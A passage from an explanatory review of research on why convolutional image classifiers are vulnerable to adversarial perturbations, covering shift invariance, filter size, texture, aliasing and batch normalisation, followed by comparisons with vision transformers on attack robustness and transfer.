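√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d,

which is 1/32 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 1/224 for one of 224 by 224. In the smaller image, each pixel changes by about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit file. A file can't record that, but the attacker could darken one pixel in eight by a single step instead.

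Ge and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers and circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Averaging all the shifted copies of an image gives a uniform image with the original's average brightness. If a linear classifier gives every copy the same label, it must also give that label to the uniform image. Such a classifier can therefore separate two classes only if every image in one class is brighter on average than every image in the other, and its margin is the difference in average brightness.

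"Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness" proves that the dot example, in which one training image is a white dot on grey and the other a black dot on grey, still holds for an idealised two-layer ReLU network of infinite width. The fully connected version labels a new image by which training image it resembles more. The convolutional version, with global average pooling, labels it by whether it is brighter or darker than grey on average. Real networks behaved as predicted, with an attack fooling the fully connected one at a distance close to 1 and the CNN at about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels.

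A nonlinear classifier can be shift invariant without being this fragile. For example, it could compare how far the brightest and darkest pixels are from grey. This rule also ignores the dot's position, and fooling it takes a change of about 0.7 whatever the size of the image. The CNN is fragile because training leads it to average brightness even though a safer rule exists.

Ge and colleagues then tested real images with PGD attacks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, they compared fully connected networks with fully shift-invariant CNNs with one convolutional layer. Both had similar accuracy on clean images, but the fully connected networks were more accurate under attack, especially with large budgets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under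 attack.

Fully connected networks do badly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so on those datasets the researchers compared CNNs that are shift-invariant to different degrees. They measured shift invariance with a consistency score, the percentage of cases in which a network gives two shifted copies of an image the same label. AlexNet, which ends in fully connected layers instead of average pooling, scored 34.79% on CIFAR-10, while all five ResNets scored above 75%. On ImageNet, AlexNet scored 78.11% and the other networks scored above 85%. AlexNet was less accurate than the ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack grew stronger. It was also much more robust than the other networks on ImageNet.

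The dot example proves that shift invariance can cause vulnerability. The comparison on large networks shows only that the two occur together, because AlexNet is also shallower, older and less accurate than a ResNet. The smaller experiments used ten-step attacks, which are a weaker test than AutoAttack.

Shift invariance can make a network less robust or more robust, depending on the data. Ge and colleagues built two artificial datasets with 2,000 input values per example. In the first, each class consisted of random vectors at right angles to each other. Shifting such a vector produces new directions, so a shift-invariant network has to fit far more than the training examples. With 50 vectors per class, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the CNN. In the second dataset, the examples were sine and cosine waves. A shifted wave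 is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions. The CNN was more robust on this dataset, with an average distance of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network.

In another dataset, the researchers gave all the examples in a class a common component, which keeps the classes apart however many examples there are. As they strengthened this component, a fully connected network became more robust, and the number of examples affected its robustness less. They tentatively concluded that shifts do harm more by bringing the classes closer together than by raising the dimension of the data.

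### Small filters and fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like the gradient of a sky, and the highest-frequency wave alternates from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is. Adversarial perturbations for ordinary CNNs tend to be mostly high-frequency, which is partly why they look like faint noise.

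*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) traces this to the small size of the filters. The argument rests on the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. A filter as wide as the image can match one slow wave and ignore all others, but a filter three pixels wide cannot, because a slow wave hardly changes over three pixels. Even a blurring filter, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, passes half the strength of a wave that repeats every four pixels.

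Ortega Caro and colleagues combined the uncertainty principle with a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) about linear networks, which have no ReLUs. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and the theorem describes which of them gradient descent reaches. A fully connected linear network reaches a solution with small weights overall, while a convolutional one with image-sized filters reaches a solution that uses few frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that shrinking the filters pushes the convolutional solution towards high frequencies, and they prove a version of this claim for linear networks. The uncertainty principle by itself implies only that a small filter spreads over many frequencies. The training data also affect which of those frequencies the network uses.

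The experiments fit this explanation. The researchers trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network, a CNN with image-sized filters, a CNN with small filters, and a locally connected network, which uses small filters but learns separate weights for each position. They then calculated the frequencies in each network's adversarial perturbations. The CNN with small filters had the most high-frequency perturbations. The locally connected network had less of this bias, so both small filters and shared weights are needed to produce it. The difference between the networks disappeared on MNIST, where the digits contain little useful fine detail.

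Increasing the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels reduced the share of high-frequency energy in what the network had learned, especially in deeper networks. The journal version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), adds more datasets and compares public networks trained on ImageNet. In that comparison, the adversarial perturbations for CNNs were higher in frequency than those for networks without convolution.

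In another experiment, the researchers hid a cue in CIFAR-10 images. For each class, they drew a fixed random pattern, kept only its low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that picked up the cue could label the images almost perfectly without recognising any object. The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

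| Network | No cue | Low-frequency cue | Medium-frequency cue | High-frequency cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights | 42.5% | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Image-sized filters, shared weights | 40.1% | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

Every network learned to use the low-frequency cue, but only the CNN with small filters made full use of the high-frequency one. A fully connected linear network can represent any linear function of the image, including the one the small-filter CNN learned, which scored 98.47%, but training led it to a different solution that missed the high-frequency cue. Depth also mattered, since a small-filter CNN with one hidden layer reached only 53.60%. Results were similar for networks with ReLUs when the researchers scattered a cue over a random fifth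 of all frequencies. A small-filter CNN reached 98.8%, and a fully connected network reached 59.6%.

These experiments changed the architecture and measured the result, so they are good evidence that small shared filters cause high-frequency perturbations. But they do not show that such filters make a network easier to fool. Ortega Caro and colleagues report that removing convolution reduced the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". PGD succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for all 18 networks they tested, including fully connected networks and vision transformers. An attack this strong can't reveal smaller differences in robustness, so the experiment doesn't show whether a CNN could be fooled by a smaller perturbation than the other networks.

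### Average brightness and fine detail

The two accounts seem to conflict. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only an image's average brightness, which is its lowest frequency. But according to the argument about small filters, the weakness is at high frequencies.

The conflict disappears when we consider the type of classifier. Shifting an image moves the peaks and troughs of its waves but does not change how strong the waves are. A linear classifier responds to where the peaks lie, so a shift can turn a positive score into a negative one. Average brightness is the only component with no peaks to move, which is why it is the only one a linear classifier can use under the brightness theorem.

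A CNN with ReLUs can measure how strong a wave is. A filter tuned to fine stripes gives positive sums at some positions and negative sums at others, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The average of what remains grows with the contrast of the stripes, wherever they are. Such a network is shift-invariant but can still depend on fine detail. The sine-wave experiment by Ge and colleagues confirms this. The waves all have an average brightness of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could have separated them. The CNN did separate them, and it was more robust than the fully connected network.

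The dot example is special because a white dot and a black dot contain the same waves at the same strengths. Average brightness therefore distinguishes them, but wave strength does not. The brightness theorem does not cover the linear networks in the planted-cue experiment, because those networks end in a fully connected layer instead of an average, which makes their output depend on position.

The two accounts may still have something in common. If a network adds up evidence from every position, an attacker can repeat a tiny change across the whole image so that the effects add up, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. In the dot example the repeated change is a uniform darkening, and in a photograph it would more often be a fine pattern. Neither team tested this conjecture.

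### Texture

Fine patterns also make up textures such as fur or elephant skin. If CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture, a perturbation too faint to change an object's outline might still change the texture the network relies on.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and CNNs classified 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either class, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The CNNs ResNet-50 and VGG-16 chose the texture 77.9% and 82.8% of the time, respectively.

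Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias toward texture comes from the training data, not from convolution. They made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it classified by shape rather than texture in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. Local patterns are enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images.

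The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet also classified images more accurately under noise, changes of contrast and most other distortions, but not under blurring. These distortions are not adversarial, so the result is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that CNNs rely on texture at all. They object that the mixed images were unfair because the texture often covered the background as well as the object and contained recognisable pieces of shape. They also object that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Finally, they argue that a forced choice between two cues shows which is more prominent, but a network may not need that cue to recognise ordinary photographs.

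Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt the overall shape and a finer one to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

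| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

The older ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost nearly three quarters of it without local shape. Modern training, with stronger regularisation and more varied images, made the same architecture much less dependent on local shape. This did not work for every design, since MobileNetV3, a small CNN, kept only 21.7% of its accuracy without local shape. ResNet-50s also depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.

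Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the suppression is incomplete. In their measurements, the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture, so some of the remaining 79.5% may come from the texture it left. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. But according to both studies, a standard CNN depends heavily on small-scale patterns, and different training can change this.

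Neither study attacked its networks with adversarial examples. The evidence that does involve attacks is correlational. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that earlier work found adversarially trained networks to rely more on shape. Adversarial training may produce both the robustness and the reliance on shape, without either causing the other. The same paper cites a training method that increased reliance on shape without making networks more robust to common corruptions such as noise and blur. Texture reliance therefore accompanies adversarial vulnerability, but these experiments do not show that it causes the vulnerability.

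### Downsampling and aliasing

CNNs shrink their grids of numbers between layers to save computation and so that each later filter covers more of the image. A common method is to keep every second value in each direction and discard the rest. This can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one, an effect called aliasing, which is also why a striped shirt can shimmer on television.

Suppose an attacker takes a row of grey pixels and alternately brightens one by 0.03 and darkens the next by 0.03. The average brightness stays the same, and the pattern is hard to see. If the network keeps only the first, third and fifth pixels and so on, all the values that remain are brighter by 0.03. The invisible stripes have become a uniform change. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, give the general formula for a row of values:

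Y(ω) = ½ [X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π)].

Here X describes the waves in the original row, Y describes those in the shortened row, and ω is the frequency, from 0 for a uniform value to π for a value that alternates at every step. The second term is the aliased part. At ω = 0 it equals X(π), so the finest stripes in the original add directly to the average brightness of the shortened row. Blurring the row before shortening it, which engineers call anti-aliasing, removes this term.

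Aliasing also makes most CNNs only roughly shift-invariant. Moving an image by one pixel changes which values the network keeps, and Chaman and Dokmanić cite a finding that such a shift can change a CNN's output with 30% probability. An attacker can exploit this by moving the image, without adding noise. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), such attacks have lowered classifiers' accuracy by more than 20%. A one-pixel shift looks harmless to a person, but it can change many pixel values by a lot, so it usually exceeds the small limits on pixel changes used for ordinary adversarial examples.

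Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether aliasing also matters for small perturbations. They added blurring before each downsampling step and around the ReLUs and pooling layers, and they changed the ReLU so that it always lets at least 60% of the values in a channel through. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 then responded to a 20-step PGD attack as follows:

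| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| Blurred once, at the input | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% |

Anti-aliasing made a large difference at the smallest perturbation budget and very little at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 4.04% to 21.83%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 66.61% to 48.53%.

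The researchers changed the network and then attacked it, so their result is evidence that aliasing causes some of the vulnerability. However, the changes did more than reduce aliasing, which weakens this evidence. They removed fine detail in general, which would also weaken the high-frequency bias of small filters, and the altered ReLU makes the network closer to linear. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that PGD is a fair test because every step of their network has a usable gradient, but they did not use AutoAttack.

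*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021), however, concludes that aliasing does not look like the main weakness behind adversarial attacks. It reports that roughly half of the frequency components in a CNN's intermediate layers suffer from aliasing on ordinary images, and that attacking the network with 100 steps of PGD raised this share only slightly. Aliasing could still play a smaller role, because an attacker could exploit existing aliasing without increasing it. Together with the table, this result suggests that aliasing contributes to vulnerability at small budgets but is not the main cause.

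The anti-aliasing results seem to conflict with those on shift invariance. Blurring before downsampling makes a CNN more consistent under shifts, which should make it less robust if Ge and colleagues are right about large networks, but the blurred networks were more robust. This is probably because blurring also removes fine detail, which helps robustness more than the added invariance hurts it. Chaman and Dokmanić's downsampling method could test this explanation. It compares every grid of values that downsampling could keep and chooses the one with the most energy, so a shifted image leads to the same choice. This makes a CNN completely invariant to circular shifts without blurring, so attacking such a network would show the effect of invariance alone.

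### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a layer that makes training faster and more stable. During training, it takes the responses of one channel to a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, the network uses fixed values of the mean and standard deviation. Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges any change that an attacker has made to the responses. If the standard deviation is 0.1, for example, the division multiplies the change by ten.

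Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that batch normalisation lowers robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. When they replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the link between vulnerability and input dimension disappeared. Vulnerability therefore doesn't have to grow with image size in a trained network, as it did in the measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Galloway and colleagues note that their results agree with a theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation makes gradients explode, which would give an attacker larger gradients to follow.

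*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes a different mechanism, in which adversarial images shift the means and standard deviations that the normalisation layer estimates. As evidence, it cites Xie and colleagues, who trained networks on clean and adversarial images together and got better results by giving each kind its own normalisation layers. This mechanism can matter during adversarial training, but it explains less about an ordinary network in use, where the stored means and standard deviations stay the same whatever image the attacker submits.

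There is stronger evidence that batch normalisation causes vulnerability than that texture does, because removing the layer and measuring the difference tests it directly. But batch normalisation is not a property of convolution, since fully connected networks can use it too, and CNNs are vulnerable without it. In the ImageNet comparison by Ge and colleagues, VGG networks without batch normalisation were still much less robust than AlexNet. AlexNet doesn't use batch normalisation either, and Szegedy and colleagues fooled it in 2013, two years before batch normalisation was introduced.

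## Are CNNs more vulnerable than other networks in practice?

If convolution makes networks much more vulnerable, CNNs should fail more often under attack than networks without it. Researchers usually compare them with vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then combine information from all the patches, using weights that the network recalculates for each image. In 2021, soon after ViTs caught up with CNNs on ImageNet, several teams reported that ViTs were harder to fool.

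### The evidence for transformers

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked public ResNets, ViTs and MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer works on patches, like a ViT, but uses fully connected layers instead of attention. They ran 20 iterations of PGD, with budgets from a tenth of a brightness step to three brightness steps. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

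| Network | No attack | 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 99.5 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 9.3 | 22.6 | 63.6 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary ImageNet only | 14.4 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| ViT-L/16, ordinary ImageNet only | 20.8 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 96.2 | 100 |

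At 0.3/255, the ViT-B/16 with extra pretraining classified 36% of the images correctly, compared with 14% for ResNet-50. Most of this advantage remained when the ViT was trained only on ordinary ImageNet. At the smallest budget, the attack caused errors on about 30% of the images that the large ViT in the fourth row had first classified correctly, and about the same share for ResNet-50. The large ViT's accuracy under attack is lower than ResNet-50's mainly because it misclassified more images without any attack.

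The advantage is real, but it appears with changes too small to matter much in practice. An image file can't record a change of 0.3 brightness steps, and at one full step every network in the table failed on at least 96% of the images.

The ViTs had a clearer advantage against attackers without access to the weights. Benz and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, on 100 images. The changes it found had an average ℓ2 size of 1.74 for ResNet-50, 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 7.41 for ViT-L/16. The white-box Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, found much smaller changes of 0.37, 0.47 and 0.46. Adversarial examples therefore lie almost as close to an image for a ViT as for a ResNet, but an attacker who can only submit images has more trouble finding them for a ViT.

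To explain the difference, Benz and colleagues built a task much like the dot example of Ge and colleagues. One class was a single picture of a vertical black stripe on grey, and the other was a single picture of a horizontal one. They trained a fully connected network, a CNN and a ViT, each with between 4.5 and 5 million weights, on these two images. The C&W attack needed a change of size 12.55 to fool the CNN, 25.06 for the fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT. The DDN attack needed 17.36, 25.39 and 59.99, respectively. Both attacks look for the smallest change, so the lower figure for each network is the better estimate. By that measure, the CNN was about half as robust as the other two, and the ViT was only slightly more robust than the fully connected network.

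The perturbations also differed: those for the fully connected network contained one stripe in the centre, where the other class has its stripe, while those for the CNN contained stripes all over the picture. If the two training stripes are the same size, the pictures have the same average brightness, so this CNN cannot have relied on brightness as the one in the dot example did. It probably added up evidence of horizontal or vertical stripes from every position, which let the attacker repeat a faint stripe everywhere. This fits the conjecture that attacks on CNNs benefit from repeating a small change across the whole image. But the task has only two images, so it illustrates a mechanism without measuring how much it matters on photographs. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability vague.

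They also acknowledge that public models differ in more than architecture. Their ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights and their ResNet-50 about 25 million, and the two were trained differently.

### A comparison at matched size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier comparisons for these differences in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on clean images (76.9% and 76.8%).

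With a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. With the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

Comparing the two architectures at 4/255 therefore requires adversarial training. Bai and colleagues trained both networks on adversarial examples made with a single attack step, to save computing time. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 then scored 26.41% and the transformer, DeiT-S, scored 35.50%. The difference may not come from the architecture alone, because the networks also used different activation functions. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. DeiT-S uses GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU has nearly the same shape as ReLU, but its slope changes smoothly.

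| Adversarially trained network | Clean images | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU removed the whole gap. According to earlier work that Bai and colleagues cite, the sudden change in ReLU's slope weakens adversarial training. A ReLU can also mislead a one-step attack, as in the three-pixel classifier, so training against one-step attacks may have made the problem worse.

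The training recipe mattered about as much as the activation function. DeiT-S is normally trained on heavily altered images, and adding adversarial perturbations to these made the task too hard, leaving its accuracy at only about 4% under a short PGD attack. When Bai and colleagues increased the alterations gradually over the first ten passes through the training data, this rose to about 44%. With the standard ResNet recipe instead, DeiT-S had 31.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, about the same as the ResNet-50 with ReLU. A team that used the ResNet recipe for both networks would have concluded that the architectures were equally robust, but at a much lower level.

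This is the best-controlled evidence on the question, but it covers only one pair of small networks. Part of transformers' apparent advantage came from a component that works equally well in a CNN.

### Patches on the image

Some attackers change a small part of the image by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. The change can be plainly visible, like a sticker on a road sign, so the result is not an adversarial example in the small-perturbation sense. Bai and colleagues used an attack that covers at most 10% of the image with four textured patches. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 had 19.7% accuracy under this attack and DeiT-S had 47.7%.

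Again, the difference came from training. The DeiT recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so the network learns to cope with foreign patches. ResNet-50 had been trained without such alterations. Training it with CutMix raised its accuracy under the patch attack to 49.1%, and adding RandAug, which applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes, raised it to 52.4%, higher than DeiT-S. ResNet-50 was also more accurate than DeiT-S when the attacker could use ten patches, at 34.5% against 28.9%.

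DeiT-S kept a clear lead on images that were difficult for other reasons, such as weather, blur or an unusual setting. Bai and colleagues found that its architecture explained most of this lead. Transformers' reputation for robustness is therefore partly justified, but handling these images is different from resisting an attacker who uses the network's gradients.

### Stronger attacks, and attacks that cross over

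*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets with extensive pretraining. It used six white-box attacks: FGSM; PGD; C&W; a version of PGD that builds up momentum from earlier steps; AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size; and BPDA, which is designed for networks with obscured gradients. The perturbation budget was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.062 for ImageNet, where the usual budget is about a quarter of that.

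The networks' ranking depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a CNN was the most robust against FGSM: the larger BiT model kept 85.2% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for the largest ViT and 29.0% for the larger ResNet. But PGD reduced the BiT model's accuracy to 0.0% and the ViT's to 1.2%, and both C&W and the step-adjusting PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0.0%. The ImageNet results followed the same pattern. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs offer no additional security against an attacker who has the weights.

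This is consistent with the measurements by Benz and colleagues, because the two studies allowed changes of very different sizes. A ViT can tolerate a slightly larger change than a ResNet and still fail completely when the attacker can change every pixel by 16 brightness steps.

Mahmood and colleagues also tested transfer attacks. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked the surrogate with FGSM, PGD and the momentum method, and reported the highest error rate that any of the three caused in the target.

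| Surrogate → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (ResNet-50 size) → ViT-L/16 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| ViT-L/16 → BiT (ResNet-50 size) | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

Adversarial examples made on the CNN rarely fooled the transformer, but the reverse was much more common. Benz and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with perturbations of up to 16/255. ViT-B/16 misclassified 17.7% of the examples made on ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 misclassified 31.7% of those made on ViT-B/16. The rates were far higher within a family, at 84.7% from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 and 81.6% from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

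These results suggest that CNNs are easier targets for transfer attacks. However, the transformers in these pairs were also larger than most of the CNNs, and neither study separated the effect of size from that of attention. Transfer was also low between some networks that both use convolution. Mahmood and colleagues treat BiT models and ordinary ResNets as separate families because examples generally did not transfer between them. Even between two BiT models trained on ImageNet, the transfer rates were only 28% and 24.9%. Low transfer therefore does not always mean that only one of the networks uses convolution.

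Mahmood and colleagues combined a ViT and a BiT model into one classifier, reasoning that a single image would rarely fool both. The combined classifier worked well against attackers without the weights and did not lose accuracy on clean images. It failed against an attacker who had both sets of weights and combined the two networks' gradients into one attack. Adversarial examples that fool both networks exist, but an attack on only one network seldom finds them.

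### Comparisons of robust networks

Newer comparisons focus on adversarially trained networks, since others score zero at standard perturbation budgets. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the most extensive comparison of pretrained networks, fine-tunes 40 backbones for robustness on six small datasets, including images of flowers, aircraft and satellite views. The backbones cover 19 architectures and have 5 to 90 million weights. The paper then measures their accuracy on clean images, on images with common distortions such as noise and blur, and under AutoAttack with three measures of perturbation size.

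Among networks fine-tuned in every layer for 50 passes through the data, the CNN ConvNeXt-B ranked first, with an average accuracy of 66% across all datasets and tests. ConvNeXt is a CNN design from 2022 that borrows from transformers, and ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on labelled photographs from the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes. Two hybrids, which mix convolution with attention, came second and third. CNNs also gave the best result on each of the six datasets, and the three best medium-sized networks were all versions of ConvNeXt. Among the smallest networks, a hybrid did best.

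The CNNs' lead depended partly on the training method. The researchers compared classic adversarial training with TRADES, which trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when an attack changes the predicted probabilities. CNNs and hybrids did better with TRADES, while attention-based networks did about equally well with either method. The researchers expect that transformers may do better above 90 million weights. The ranking shows that a CNN can be an excellent starting point for a robust classifier when training data are scarce, but it doesn't show which architecture is best at every size.

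Transformers narrowly lead CNNs on ImageNet in the *RobustBench* ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Swin-L models take the first three places, with 59.68%, 59.56% and 58.92% robust accuracy. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image instead of across all of it. A combination of ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L is fourth with 58.50%, and the best pure CNN, ConvNeXt-L, is fifth with 58.48%. These figures come from the 2025 release but are not badly out of date, because the newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 still dated from 2024, according to *VanillaBench*.

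The ranking of the top networks differs between benchmarks. *VanillaBench* ranks a different Swin-L first, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists that same network third, with 58.92%, possibly because it also accepts results from stronger attacks tailored to a particular network.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, CNNs hold the first 42 places in the ranking at a budget of 8/255. A WideResNet leads with 73.71%, and the best transformer has 57.58%. Many of the leading CNNs trained on additional images, including some produced by generative models, and researchers have entered far more CNNs than transformers, so the 16-point gap doesn't prove that convolution is safer.

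### Why the rankings disagree

Comparing networks from the same team removes some of these differences. The next table includes two pairs from ARES, a project that trained several architectures for robustness, and two from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which compared ConvNeXts with ViTs. All figures are robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Trained by | CNN | Transformer |
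|---|---|---|
| ARES, large | ConvNeXt-L: 58.48% | Swin-L: 59.56% |
| ARES, medium | ConvNeXt-B: 55.82% | Swin-B: 56.16% |
| Singh and colleagues, medium | ConvNeXt-B: 56.14% | ViT-B: 54.66% |
| Singh and colleagues, small | ConvNeXt-T: 49.46% | ViT-S: 48.08% |
| Bai and colleagues, small | ResNet-50 with GELU: 35.51% | DeiT-S: 35.50% |

The transformer is more robust in the ARES pairs and the CNN is more robust in those of Singh and colleagues, but the gap is never more than 1.5 percentage points. Differences between training recipes are much larger. RobustBench lists a Swin-B from 2022 with 38.30% robust accuracy and one from 2023 with 56.16%, so the same architecture gained almost 18 points from better training.

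Even the choice of test images affects the scores more than the architecture does in these pairs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack results for the large ARES networks on a fixed sample of 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1% and Swin-L 62.3%, both higher than on RobustBench. Swin-L's 2.7-point increase is larger than any gap in the table.

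Their figures also show that differences in size and training can look like differences between architectures. A robust ResNet-101 scored 42.2% and a robust ViT-B scored 49.7%, but the ViT has almost twice as many weights and was trained for longer, on more strongly altered images. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which are nearly equal in size and had similar training, differed by only 2.2 points, or 22 images.

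Larger networks and datasets may raise the scores further. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a giant ViT, trained on the web dataset DataComp-1B, beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. The gain came with far more data and a much larger network, so it is weak evidence about the effect of attention itself.

Singh and colleagues found one architectural change that did help. They replaced the single step that a standard ViT uses to convert each patch into numbers with a short stack of convolutional layers. Together with changes to the training scheme, this significantly increased robustness, especially against types of perturbation not used in training. The ViTs in the table above include this change. If convolution were a major liability in adversarially trained networks, adding it to a transformer should have made the transformer less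 robust.

### What "especially exposed" can mean

The evidence doesn't show that CNNs make more errors under adversarial attack than other modern networks of similar size and training. Ordinary CNNs and transformers both fail almost completely at the usual perturbation budgets, and robust ones score within a few points of each other. An older ResNet is much weaker than a new Swin-L, but most of that difference probably comes from size and training. The remaining evidence against CNNs is that ordinary ones tolerate slightly smaller changes and may be easier targets for attackers who don't have their weights.

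The phrase could also refer to the form of the weakness, for which the evidence is stronger. The small shared filters of a CNN push adversarial perturbations towards fine detail, and the stripe experiment suggests that an attacker can repeat a pattern across the whole image. These findings help predict what a successful perturbation will look like, but not how often attacks will succeed.

Finally, CNNs could be exposed because so many developers build on the same few public checkpoints, which lets an attacker prepare attacks on a network closely related to the target. This exposure comes from reusing networks, so it would also arise if developers all started from one public transformer.

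## Why does an attack on one network fool another?

The success of transfer attacks is most puzzling when the surrogate and the target started training from different random weights, because a shared checkpoint can't explain it. The two networks still share a task, and often the training images or the architecture too.

### Transfer without shared weights

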